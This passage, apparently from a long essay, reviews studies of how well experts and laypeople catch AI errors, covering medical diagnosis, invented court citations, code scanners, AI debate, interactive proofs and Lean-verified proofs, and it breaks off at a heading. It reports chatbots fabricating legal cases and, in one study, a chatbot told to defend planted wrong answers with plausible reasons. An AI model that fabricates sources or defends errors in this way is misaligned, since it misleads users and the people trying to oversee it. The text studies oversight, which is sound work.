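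Another result in the counts favours the view that a checker must know the subject. In 44 cases the physician's first answer and CORA's suggestion were both wrong, and none of these cases ended with a right answer. Physicians finished with the right answer against CORA's advice only when they had started with that answer. In the 44 cases, some physicians may have realised that CORA was wrong but kept their own wrong answer.

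### Invented cases in court

The best-known examples of experts missing an AI's errors come from law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list and counted who had filed the material in the American cases. People representing themselves filed it in 885 cases (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives about the same split for June, when the database had 1,058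 American cases. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

This split does not show whether lawyers or laypeople are better at catching invented cases. Nobody knows how many court filings each group has written with AI, so the counts do not give an error rate for either. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court addressed the problem, not every fake citation. Some entries record only a warning. The database also contains some coding errors. Stanford CIS (2025) examined 117 American entries listed under lawyers or their staff and found that two concerned people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

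Still, 587 cases are enough to show that a legal education does not stop people from filing invented citations. They are much weaker evidence that lawyers cannot recognise one. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent decision cannot have read it, and a search of a legal database, which a layperson could also have done, would have found nothing. These lawyers never looked at the evidence, whereas the dermatologists examined it and misjudged it. In *Mata*, the judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance".

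Lawyers may fail to check AI output for errors partly because they trust the tool's provider. Most of the American entries involving lawyers do not name the AI tool, but Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 that name a product sold to lawyers. In one, *Farris*, a lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal research service Westlaw, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

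In other cases the lawyer found the error but handled it badly. A Colorado lawyer in *People v. Crabill* discovered the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, someone removed the fake cases from a filing but did not fully correct it, because the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported stayed in. The court called this a coverup, and the financial penalties came to more than $110,000.

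The database is also a poor guide to the errors that would test a lawyer's knowledge. An opponent or a judge's clerk can expose an invented case by failing to find it. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. If an argument misreads a real judgment, the lawyer, the opponent and the judge might all miss the error, and then no court would write the decision that puts it in the database. Judges are vulnerable even to invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that AI has tripped up some of them.

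### Insufficient but perhaps still necessary

Someone can accept all of these results and still believe that a checker must know the subject. The results show that expertise is not sufficient for catching AI errors, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. Good readers often overlook misprints, but that doesn't mean a person who cannot read would find them.

None of the AI experiments compared experts with laypeople, though some compared levels of experience. Experience seemed to help people reading mammograms and brain scans resist a wrong suggestion, but it did not significantly change the effect of the AI label on the Greek teachers. To catch the meiosis mistake, a reviewer apparently needed to know some biology or look it up. In the pilot for *DeepFact*, specialists in one branch of language-model research who checked a report about a neighbouring branch often took longer and made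 more errors. *DeepFact* reports this only as an impression, without figures, but it suggests that the knowledge a checker needs can be very narrow.

Invented court cases are different. Since anyone can look them up, expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary for catching them.

Expertise might be enough to catch AI errors if the expert has time, pays attention and feels free to overrule the AI, but even this narrower claim does not fit all the evidence. It fits the specialists who recognised nearly every planted error once someone had shown it to them. It fits the teachers less well, since they had a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them and still corrected only about half of the error in a mark that was too harsh. It does not fit the dermatologists who chose the right answer, read the cited passage and then changed their minds. Further conditions could cover these cases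 too, but the claim would then mean only that experts catch errors when nothing prevents them.

These errors were missed for different reasons, so they need different remedies. A firm that made its lawyers open every case they cite would catch the invented ones, and an expert who pays too little attention can slow down or ask a colleague to check too. Care alone would not have helped the raters with the biology video. Someone who does not know when a cell copies its DNA could watch it ten times without noticing the error, although they could quickly check the answer in a textbook.

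## The case that a good method can replace knowledge

Supporters of the third view argue that people without expertise can catch many AI errors, including the one about DNA, if someone sets up the task so that wrong answers are visible. How well this works depends on what it takes to expose the error.

| What exposes the error | Example | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup | A court case that does not exist | Where to look |
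| A run | A program that gives wrong totals | What the program should do |
| A comparison | Two chatbots that give different doses | Very little, but the comparison does not show which dose is wrong |
| Understanding | A legal brief that misreads a real judgment | The subject |

The same error can take understanding for one person to catch and only a simple check for another. Someone who has only the biology video needs to understand the subject to spot the mistake, while someone with a textbook can look it up. Spotting an injection flaw by reading the code takes understanding, but running the code with the name O'Brien as input exposes it. Most tools that help people check AI output work by letting them catch errors without that understanding.

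### Small checks on a large claim

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can safely accept a claim whose supporting argument they could not have produced. In their model, the person asks the AI for one detail at a time and checks it, instead of trying to follow the whole argument. Each successful check adds evidence for the claim. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, this method keeps the chance of accepting one below a chosen level, whatever the AI replies.

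Some checks are much more likely to expose errors than others. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, but the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the clash, and one who checks 30 has a 30% chance.

Suppose the AI has multiplied two large grids of numbers (matrices), A and B, and claims that the product is C. Freivalds' check takes a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which needs far less arithmetic than working out the whole product. The two results always match if C is right, but they differ at least half the time if C contains even one wrong number, because r has an even chance of picking out the column with the mistake. A wrong C has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten such checks.

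People also make mistakes when they check, so more checking isn't always better. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time, and every mistake makes a true claim look false, they will reject about 10% of true claims after five checks and 33% after 20.

The chance that a check exposes an error has to come from outside the model. We can calculate it for schedules and matrices, but nobody knows it for a page of legal advice. Breaking an argument into steps does not always make it easier to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

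### Looking things up

With a citation, a reader can check whether the source exists and supports the claim, instead of judging whether the claim is true. A search shows whether the source exists, but judging whether it supports the claim can take as much knowledge as judging the claim itself, as it apparently did for the dermatologists.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people without specialist knowledge can judge an AI's answers by looking things up. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-4 argued for one of them and was right 75% of the time. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, without chatbots.

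They ended up with the right answer 74% of the time, about what they would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answer. They may still have caught some errors, but if so they rejected about as many of its right answers. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4, and they did no better (73%). One question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant that someone at a funeral could only cry. The list suggested looking up the two verbs, which would probably have answered it. The law and surgery questions had fewer such shortcuts because the researchers had reworded them so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text. Experts judged that when GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on its list would probably point a layperson in a useful direction, but often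 fewer than half would, so a layperson had to work out which items mattered.

### Running and scanning code

Running a program exposes an error only if someone tries an input that triggers it and knows what the right result would be. Using a security scanner takes less knowledge, because the scanner searches the code for known dangerous patterns without running it. It can flag an injection flaw for a programmer who has never heard of injection.

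In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) built scanners into an automatic repair process. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks prone to nine kinds of security weakness. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, examined the code, and a second AI reviewed it. The first AI then used the review, along with written guidance on each kind of weakness, to repair its program. The average number of scanner findings per program fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. When the AI also received the scanners' findings, the number fell by 57%.

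These are large improvements for a process that needed no security expert to look at any individual program. But repairs introduced a new kind of finding in 15% to 22% of cases. Even with the scanners' findings, between a quarter and a third of the programs still had at least one finding at the end. Surikov also measured success with the same two scanners and chose the kinds of weakness partly because the scanners cover them, so these figures exclude any flaw that neither scanner can detect.

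A user who knows little about security still has to decide what to do with a scanner's warning, and scanners can raise many false alarms. Surikov cites a system in which a language model reviewed scanner warnings in context and cut false alarms by 91%.

### Comparing answers and asking for criticism

Besides comparing two chatbots, a user can compare several answers from one. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban. They advised participants to ask for specific facts, ask about each possible answer separately, and have the chatbot explain its reasoning. Each person had four questions, and GPT-3.5's answer to one of them, recorded beforehand, was wrong.

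In 72 of those 192 cases (37.5%), the person reached the right answer. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, the person got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from several replies, or both. When the chatbot's recorded answer was right, people rejected it about 18% of the time. These two rates give a d′ of about 0.6, so people had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. But their overall accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recorded answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions will also fail with a model that is consistently wrong.

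A second AI can also act as a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. In the paper's own experiment, one AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI, rather than a person, decided whether it was right.

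In three of the five combinations of models, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before. The critic had no effect in the other two. In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a good critic can supply an input that makes a program fail. The judge can then run the program on that input without understanding the rest of the code.

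A person who uses a critique this way needs only enough knowledge to check the critic's point, but they may look less hard for problems the critic missed. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study in which a detailed AI critique covered a broad range of issues but could also influence which issues human supervisors paid attention to.

### Two AIs and a judge

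In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise very capable AI systems, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported an early success. Debaters with access to a science-fiction story argued over a question about it in front of judges who had not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the judges could instead question a single AI, which argued for a wrong answer half the time, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%.

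These judges were non-experts only in that they had not read the story. They could understand any passage the debaters quoted, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. The experiment shows that debate can bring out evidence for people able to recognise it. Two later experiments used questions about subjects the judges did not know.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. The AIs had reference sources and cited them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, and arranged for about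 half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Both experiments also included a single adviser that was wrong half the time.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but far less than it helped the judges who lacked only a story. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the improvement was significant, but judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only slightly above it, at 57.6%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to rule out that the final score was luck.

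The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in practice, because the adviser was wrong half the time and few people would keep using a chatbot that unreliable. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges behaved the same way with a more reliable adviser, they would be more accurate than they were with debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time.

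Debate still looks better for catching errors. Judges with a single adviser rejected 37% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, a d′ of about 0.7. If one side of the debate had been a chatbot's answer, and judges were right 70% of the time whether that answer was right or wrong, they would have rejected 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, a d′ of about 1.0. On these assumptions, debate made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and also much readier to reject what an AI told them. If the AI was usually right, and rejecting a right answer did as much harm as accepting a wrong one, the harm from rejecting more right answers would outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

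Several laypeople may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy did not improve further when judges discussed the debate with one another. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of all judgments. These results suggest a way to use people who know little about a subject, but about a third of the group decisions were still wrong.

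### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

An explanation can improve people's decisions by persuading them to accept right answers or by helping them notice wrong ones.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from written descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

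Their other results give this conclusion little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time, and those who saw the short answer did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the explanation with it was correct. When GPT-4 was right, they agreed with it 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% with the short answer. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from radiologists accepting correct advice more often.

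GPT-4 also gave better advice when asked to reason step by step, with 16 right diagnoses out of 20 instead of 15. To separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice, the researchers looked only at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Judging by the published percentages, there were only eight such cases, and step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference on them. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right still favoured it (p = 0.016). The format may well help, but the experiment does not show that it helps radiologists catch errors. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

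The list of five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong answer. When the AI's top suggestion was wrong, they still gave it as their diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. A longer explanation is therefore not always safer, either for these specialists or for the laypeople who sorted moles. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant overall effect on how well people and AI performed together.

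Vicente and Matute tested a simpler aid, a warning that the AI can make mistakes. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. They knew the rule and could see the cells. The warning reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but people with the AI still made more errors than those without it. An AI's suggestions can cause mistakes even when a task needs almost no knowledge and people know that the AI is fallible.

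### When a machine checks the proof

Mathematics comes closest to letting people check an answer without understanding it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against a small set of logical rules. It rejects a proof if any step breaks a rule, however convincing the proof might seem to a reader.

In November 2026, Lean accepted an OpenAI model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the conjecture concerns the diameters of polyhedra. A polyhedron is a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the most edges one may need to walk along to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. A cube has six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of three.

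Warren Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron's diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. For the cube, the limit is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded the limit by only 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n² or n³d, might limit the diameter of every polyhedron. The AI proved that none does. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, places the result among major AI-driven advances in all areas of mathematics.

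Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the disproof runs to 57 pages. Researchers had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, so they could not judge the proof by whether its conclusion looked plausible. But anyone who trusts the proof checker Lean can accept the result without reading the argument. This is a clear exception to the claim that laypeople have no indirect sign that reliably tracks whether each answer is correct.

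Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone must still check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose the formal statement were that some polyhedron has a diameter greater than n², when the intended one was that for every polynomial limit, some polyhedron exceeds it. Lean would still accept a proof of the weaker statement. A mistake in the definition of a polyhedron could also make the result trivial. To notice such mistakes, a reader must understand the conjecture and Lean's notation, but not the proof.

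Some statements are much easier to understand than others. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes another OpenAI proof checked in Lean. The proof shows that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Most people can understand that claim within a minute, but the proof is harder to understand. Gasarch, a computer scientist, first assumed that the AI had searched for a larger version of an earlier example, but found that it had taken an entirely different approach.

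A reader also needs to know what the formal proof assumes. *The S-matrix conjecture* (Li, 2026) completes the proof of a conjecture about matrices and formalises the new part in Lean. That part assumes one result from an earlier paper, and the full theorem also relies on another mathematician's proof for odd dimensions. Lean's check does not cover either result.

### Who supplies the knowledge

The main objection is that these aids only shift the need for expertise to someone else. A specialist has to write the scanner's rules, design the proof assistant or decide which sources a chatbot may cite. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, someone has to establish how likely each check is to expose an error. The user must then choose a suitable aid, and a person who can't judge whether code is secure may not be able to judge a scanner either.

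Supporters can reply that an expert needs to do this work only once for many users. The written guidance in Surikov's experiment served every program and all four models. When one mathematician confirms that a formal statement is faithful to the original conjecture, everyone who later relies on the theorem benefits. Sometimes a builder can prove that a tool works. In *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023) verified a counterexample to Hirsch's original conjecture with a program that calculates the diameter of a polyhedron, and used another proof assistant, Coq, to prove the program correct. Users who cannot judge an aid can rely on the indirect evidence Goldman described, such as specialists' published tests of it.

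The reply works for knowledge that stays the same from case to case, though everyone who uses the same scanner will miss the flaws it has no rule for. It does not cover knowledge specific to one case. A scanner's developers can write a rule against injection, but they cannot know that a manager on a certain website is allowed to edit her team's profiles but not her own salary. Someone who knows how that business works has to add that rule to the scanner, write a test for it or read the code.

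## Whether more checking helps people who know little

Often no scanner, proof assistant or specialist is available, and people are then usually told to check the AI's answer more carefully. Chatbot companies give this advice to all users, whatever their knowledge. Supporters think that anyone who slows down and opens a few sources will catch more errors. Sceptics think that extra effort does little for people who would not recognise an error if they saw it. Both sides can cite experiments. Yardim and colleagues found that simply telling freelance developers to store passwords securely greatly reduced the number who left them unprotected. But in a study by Recchia and colleagues, people without specialist knowledge researched each question for about 20 minutes and ended up about as accurate as if they had accepted every AI answer.

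### Effort, expertise and their product

A small model makes the dispute precise. Let E be checking effort, with 0 for a light check and 1 for a heavy one, and let K be knowledge of the subject, with 0 for a novice and 1 for an expert. When the AI's answer is wrong, the chance of a correct override is

P = a + b × E + c × K + d × (E × K).

Here a is a novice's chance of catching an error with a light check, b is how much heavy checking adds to that chance, and c is how much expertise adds to it when the check is light. The product E × K equals 1 only for an expert who checks heavily, so d is how much more heavy checking adds for an expert than for a novice.

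Suppose people catch and correct errors at these invented rates:

| | Light checking | Heavy checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Experts | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

Then a is 0.10, b is 0.05, c is 0.40 and d is 0.25. Because d, the coefficient on the product term, is positive, effort is more productive for people who know more. If d were zero, heavy checking would catch the same number of extra errors for everyone. If d were negative, novices would gain more than experts, perhaps because experts spot most errors at a glance and have few left to find.

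Whether novices should check more depends on b, not on the product term. In the example, d is large and positive, yet heavy checking still helps novices a little. If b were zero, heavy checking would waste their time, and if b were negative, it would do harm.

The sign of d can also depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in odds. If heavy checking raised the share of errors caught from 2% to 8% for novices and from 50% to 70% for experts, experts would gain more in percentage points (20 against 6), but novices' odds of catching an error would rise about fourfold and experts' a little more than twofold. Percentage points are the better scale here because they show directly how many more errors are caught.

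In theory, extra checking time could help novices either more or less than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for a hidden target. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula has no separate term for expertise, but experts would presumably have a smaller κ. Suppose κ is 5 minutes for an expert and 50 for a novice. In the first five minutes, the expert finds 63% of errors and the novice 10%. Between the 20th and 25th minutes, the expert gains one more percentage point and the novice gains six. Up to about 13 minutes, an extra minute helps the expert more, and after that it helps the novice more.

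This assumes that the novice would eventually find any error. That is reasonable for a made-up court case, but not for a flaw she wouldn't recognise even when she saw it. If she can recognise only 20% of the errors, she can't catch more than that however long she checks, and another five minutes after the first 20 minutes would help her about as little as it would help the expert.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model a similar product term, between human expertise and the evidence from an automated checker. The term is usually negative because both supply the same kind of information, so having more of one makes the other less valuable. Expertise and evidence reinforce each other only when reviewers must keep false alarms below about 2.3% and detect fewer than half of the errors, and then only over the part of that range where extra evidence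 brings increasing returns. Gan and Gan also acknowledge that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. Human effort, too, can probably either substitute for expertise or depend on it. A patient can look up a drug's maximum dose, which a pharmacist already knows, but ordering another brain scan helps only someone who can read it.

### How a benefit can look like harm

Researchers can get the answer backwards if they simply compare people who check a lot with people who check a little. Suppose 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts, with the rates in the table above, each receive one wrong answer. Suppose also that 80% of the novices check heavily, because they are unsure of themselves, but only 20% of the experts do.

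| | Heavy checkers | Errors they catch | Light checkers | Errors they catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 800 | 120 | 200 | 20 |
| Experts | 200 | 160 | 800 | 400 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 1,000 | 420 (42%) |

Heavy checking helps both novices and experts catch more errors. Overall, though, heavy checkers catch 28% of the errors and light checkers catch 42%. This is because most heavy checkers are novices, who catch fewer errors than experts, an example of Simpson's paradox.

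The mistake can also make checking look more helpful than it is. If 80% of the experts and 20% of the novices checked heavily, heavy checkers would catch 67% of the errors and light checkers 18%. This 49-point gap is much larger than the true gain from heavy checking for either experts or novices.

The direction of the bias in practice is hard to guess. One respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues was more likely to verify an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge. But Ryser and colleagues thought that a lack of expertise explained most cases in which people did not verify at all.

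Lijo's model suggests that both habits can be sensible. Suppose an error takes ten minutes to repair if the checker finds it and ten hours if it gets through. With the same values of κ as before, and an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the expert should check for about 12 minutes and the novice for about 8, because each minute of the novice's checking achieves so little. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the expert should check for 18 minutes and the novice for more than an hour. The novice should not check at all if the error rate is below about 8.5%, and the expert should not if it is below about 0.85%. So even among perfectly rational people, checking time would vary with expertise, and whether experts or novices checked longer would depend on how reliable they thought the AI was.

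A study by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, closely resembles the invented example. In it, 13 users of a customer data platform took two short timed tests with an AI assistant's help. The five novices sent it an average of 17.6 queries each, and the four experts 10.3. On the questions where they used the assistant, novices scored about 53% and experts about 71%. Anyone who pooled the participants would probably find that those who sent more queries scored lower, and might conclude that asking did harm.

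Novices and experts also queried the assistant for different reasons. Novices mostly wanted to learn things they did not know, and often typed in the exam question almost word for word. Experts mainly wanted to check what they already believed, and Li and colleagues observed that they were more likely to recognise and ignore things the assistant made up. The number of queries therefore measures checking among the experts but mostly answer-seeking among the novices. The groups had only four and five people, and the researchers inferred expertise from job roles, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement.

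### How people check

Most people who use AI already report checking it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. In reply to an open question, 890 gave a relevant answer about whether and how they check. Of these, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, such as a web search.

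The survey relied on people's own accounts and did not measure whether their checks found anything. Some respondents had stopped checking as they came to trust the AI, and others said that checking would defeat the purpose of using it. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. Because suspicion comes partly from knowing the subject, experts may check less overall but more often when a check is needed.

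Computing students report even more checking. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used a language model for an assignment said they had verified its output in some way, and about half used exactly two methods. The method they used most consistently was reasoning through the answer themselves, which 71% to 82% did, depending on the assignment. This method depends more on knowing the subject than any other way of checking an answer. A student who misunderstands recursion will apply the same misunderstanding when she checks the AI's recursive function, even if she spends a long time on it.

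### Laypeople who tried hard

The best-known evidence that effort cannot replace knowledge comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a test of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. Other specialists in the same field answered about 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields, who had doctorates or were working towards them, answered about 34% correctly, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and had full access to the web. Each question had four options, so guessing would have given 25%.

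This striking result is about answering questions, not checking answers. A checker starts with a proposed answer and only has to decide whether it is wrong, which can be much easier. The study also had no group that spent only a few minutes per question, so we can't tell how much the half hour helped. And the question writers were trying to stump non-experts who had a search engine, so non-experts would probably do better on ordinary questions.

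Judging by the scores, specialists could check an AI well by working out their own answers and rejecting any AI answer that differed, but non-experts would do much worse. Suppose each group's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and fell evenly on the three wrong options. Non-experts would reject 78% of the AI's wrong answers but also 66% of its right ones, for a d′ of about 0.4. Specialists would reject 88% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.6. They would also correct 65% of the AI's errors, compared with 34% for non-experts.

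In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) logged people's checks of AI answers as they made them. They gave 192 people without medical jobs, nearly all of them graduates, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o-mini, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the display, three of which showed how uncertain the AI was.

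| What the display showed | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 53% | 18% | about 1.0 |
| One score for the whole answer | 44% | 23% | about 0.6 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 49% | 18% | about 0.9 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 42% | 12% | about 1.0 |

In every group, people rejected wrong answers much more often than right ones. This is further evidence against the strong claim that laypeople cannot tell them apart, although some participants may have had relevant beliefs of their own. But participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues point out that many checked and still missed the errors. One participant who described searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results got half the questions right.

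Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task and people's ability limit what checking can achieve. That may well be true, but the study had no medically trained group, so it cannot show that ability was the limit. Time could also have been a limit, since the session took 24 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, which leaves less than three minutes per question.

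The random assignment also gives some indication of how much checking helped. People who saw a score for each step of the reasoning clicked fewer links than people who saw no uncertainty information (0.32 per question against 0.56) and made fewer searches (0.25 against 0.34), but they rejected nearly as many of the wrong answers (49% against 53%). If the links and searches had been exposing many errors, the rejection rate should have fallen further. However, the scores may have offset some of the lost checking by giving people another way to judge the answer. A rough calculation from the published margins of error also allows for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 6, so checking could have helped considerably.

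### Effort that goes to the wrong place

Extra checking helps little if the error would pass the check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot that gave planted errors. In one task, participants ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. A cluster of nine people paused for a long time and typed and deleted text in the chat window, but still adopted the chatbot's ranking. They had apparently been suspicious and tried to check. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so a follow-up question produced only more support for the wrong answer.

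In the same task, some of the people whom the errors influenced most switched between the chatbot and their answer sheet three or four times in ten seconds. Those who resisted the errors better tended to read the chatbot's reply once and then complete the ranking on their own. A researcher who measured effort by the amount of activity would have rated the first group as more diligent. (These are correlations, and the people who worked independently may also have known more.)

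Checking can even leave a novice worse off. Suppose an AI is right three times in four, so the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1. A novice looks up three facts from the answer, and all three are true. If the AI gets those facts right just as often when its conclusion is wrong, the lookups are no evidence about the conclusion, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. But if she doubles the odds after each success, she ends up at 24 to 1, or 96% sure. This could explain why research made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident even in wrong answers. The programmer whose insecure code passed his tests may have made the same mistake.

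Someone who knows the subject can choose checks that a wrong answer is likely to fail. A participant in the evaluation of *VArify*, the tool for verifying answers about food science, doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The participant opened the source and found that researchers had injected the curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment. Anyone could have understood the source, but the participant chose to check this claim, among many, because they knew enough about food to find it improbable.

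In the terms used by Blanchard and colleagues, effort increases the number of attempted verifications and knowledge increases the share that succeed. The number of successes is the attempts multiplied by that share, so it depends on the product of effort and expertise. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a positive product term. The same reasoning predicts a much smaller product term when there is only one obvious thing to check, such as whether a cited case exists.

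### Checking as a way to learn

Even a check that fails today might help a novice catch errors later. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly by trying to check them, whether or not they succeed. For example, someone might read that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial was on trained athletes. By asking whether the trial studied the right people, they practise a rule that also works for claims about reading apps or medicines. In the model, effort spent checking now would increase a person's later knowledge, which would make all their future checks more useful.

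The theory applies only when people get a correct explanation from a source other than the AI after each attempt. Students may get one from a teacher, but a person alone with a chatbot usually doesn't, and if she judges a false answer correct, she may become surer of it. Trattner offers simulations but no data from people. He cites a month-long study that gives some reason for caution. An AI improved people's judgments while they used it, but their unaided judgments of new claims became less accurate. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI could have caused the decline.

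### An experiment that could settle it

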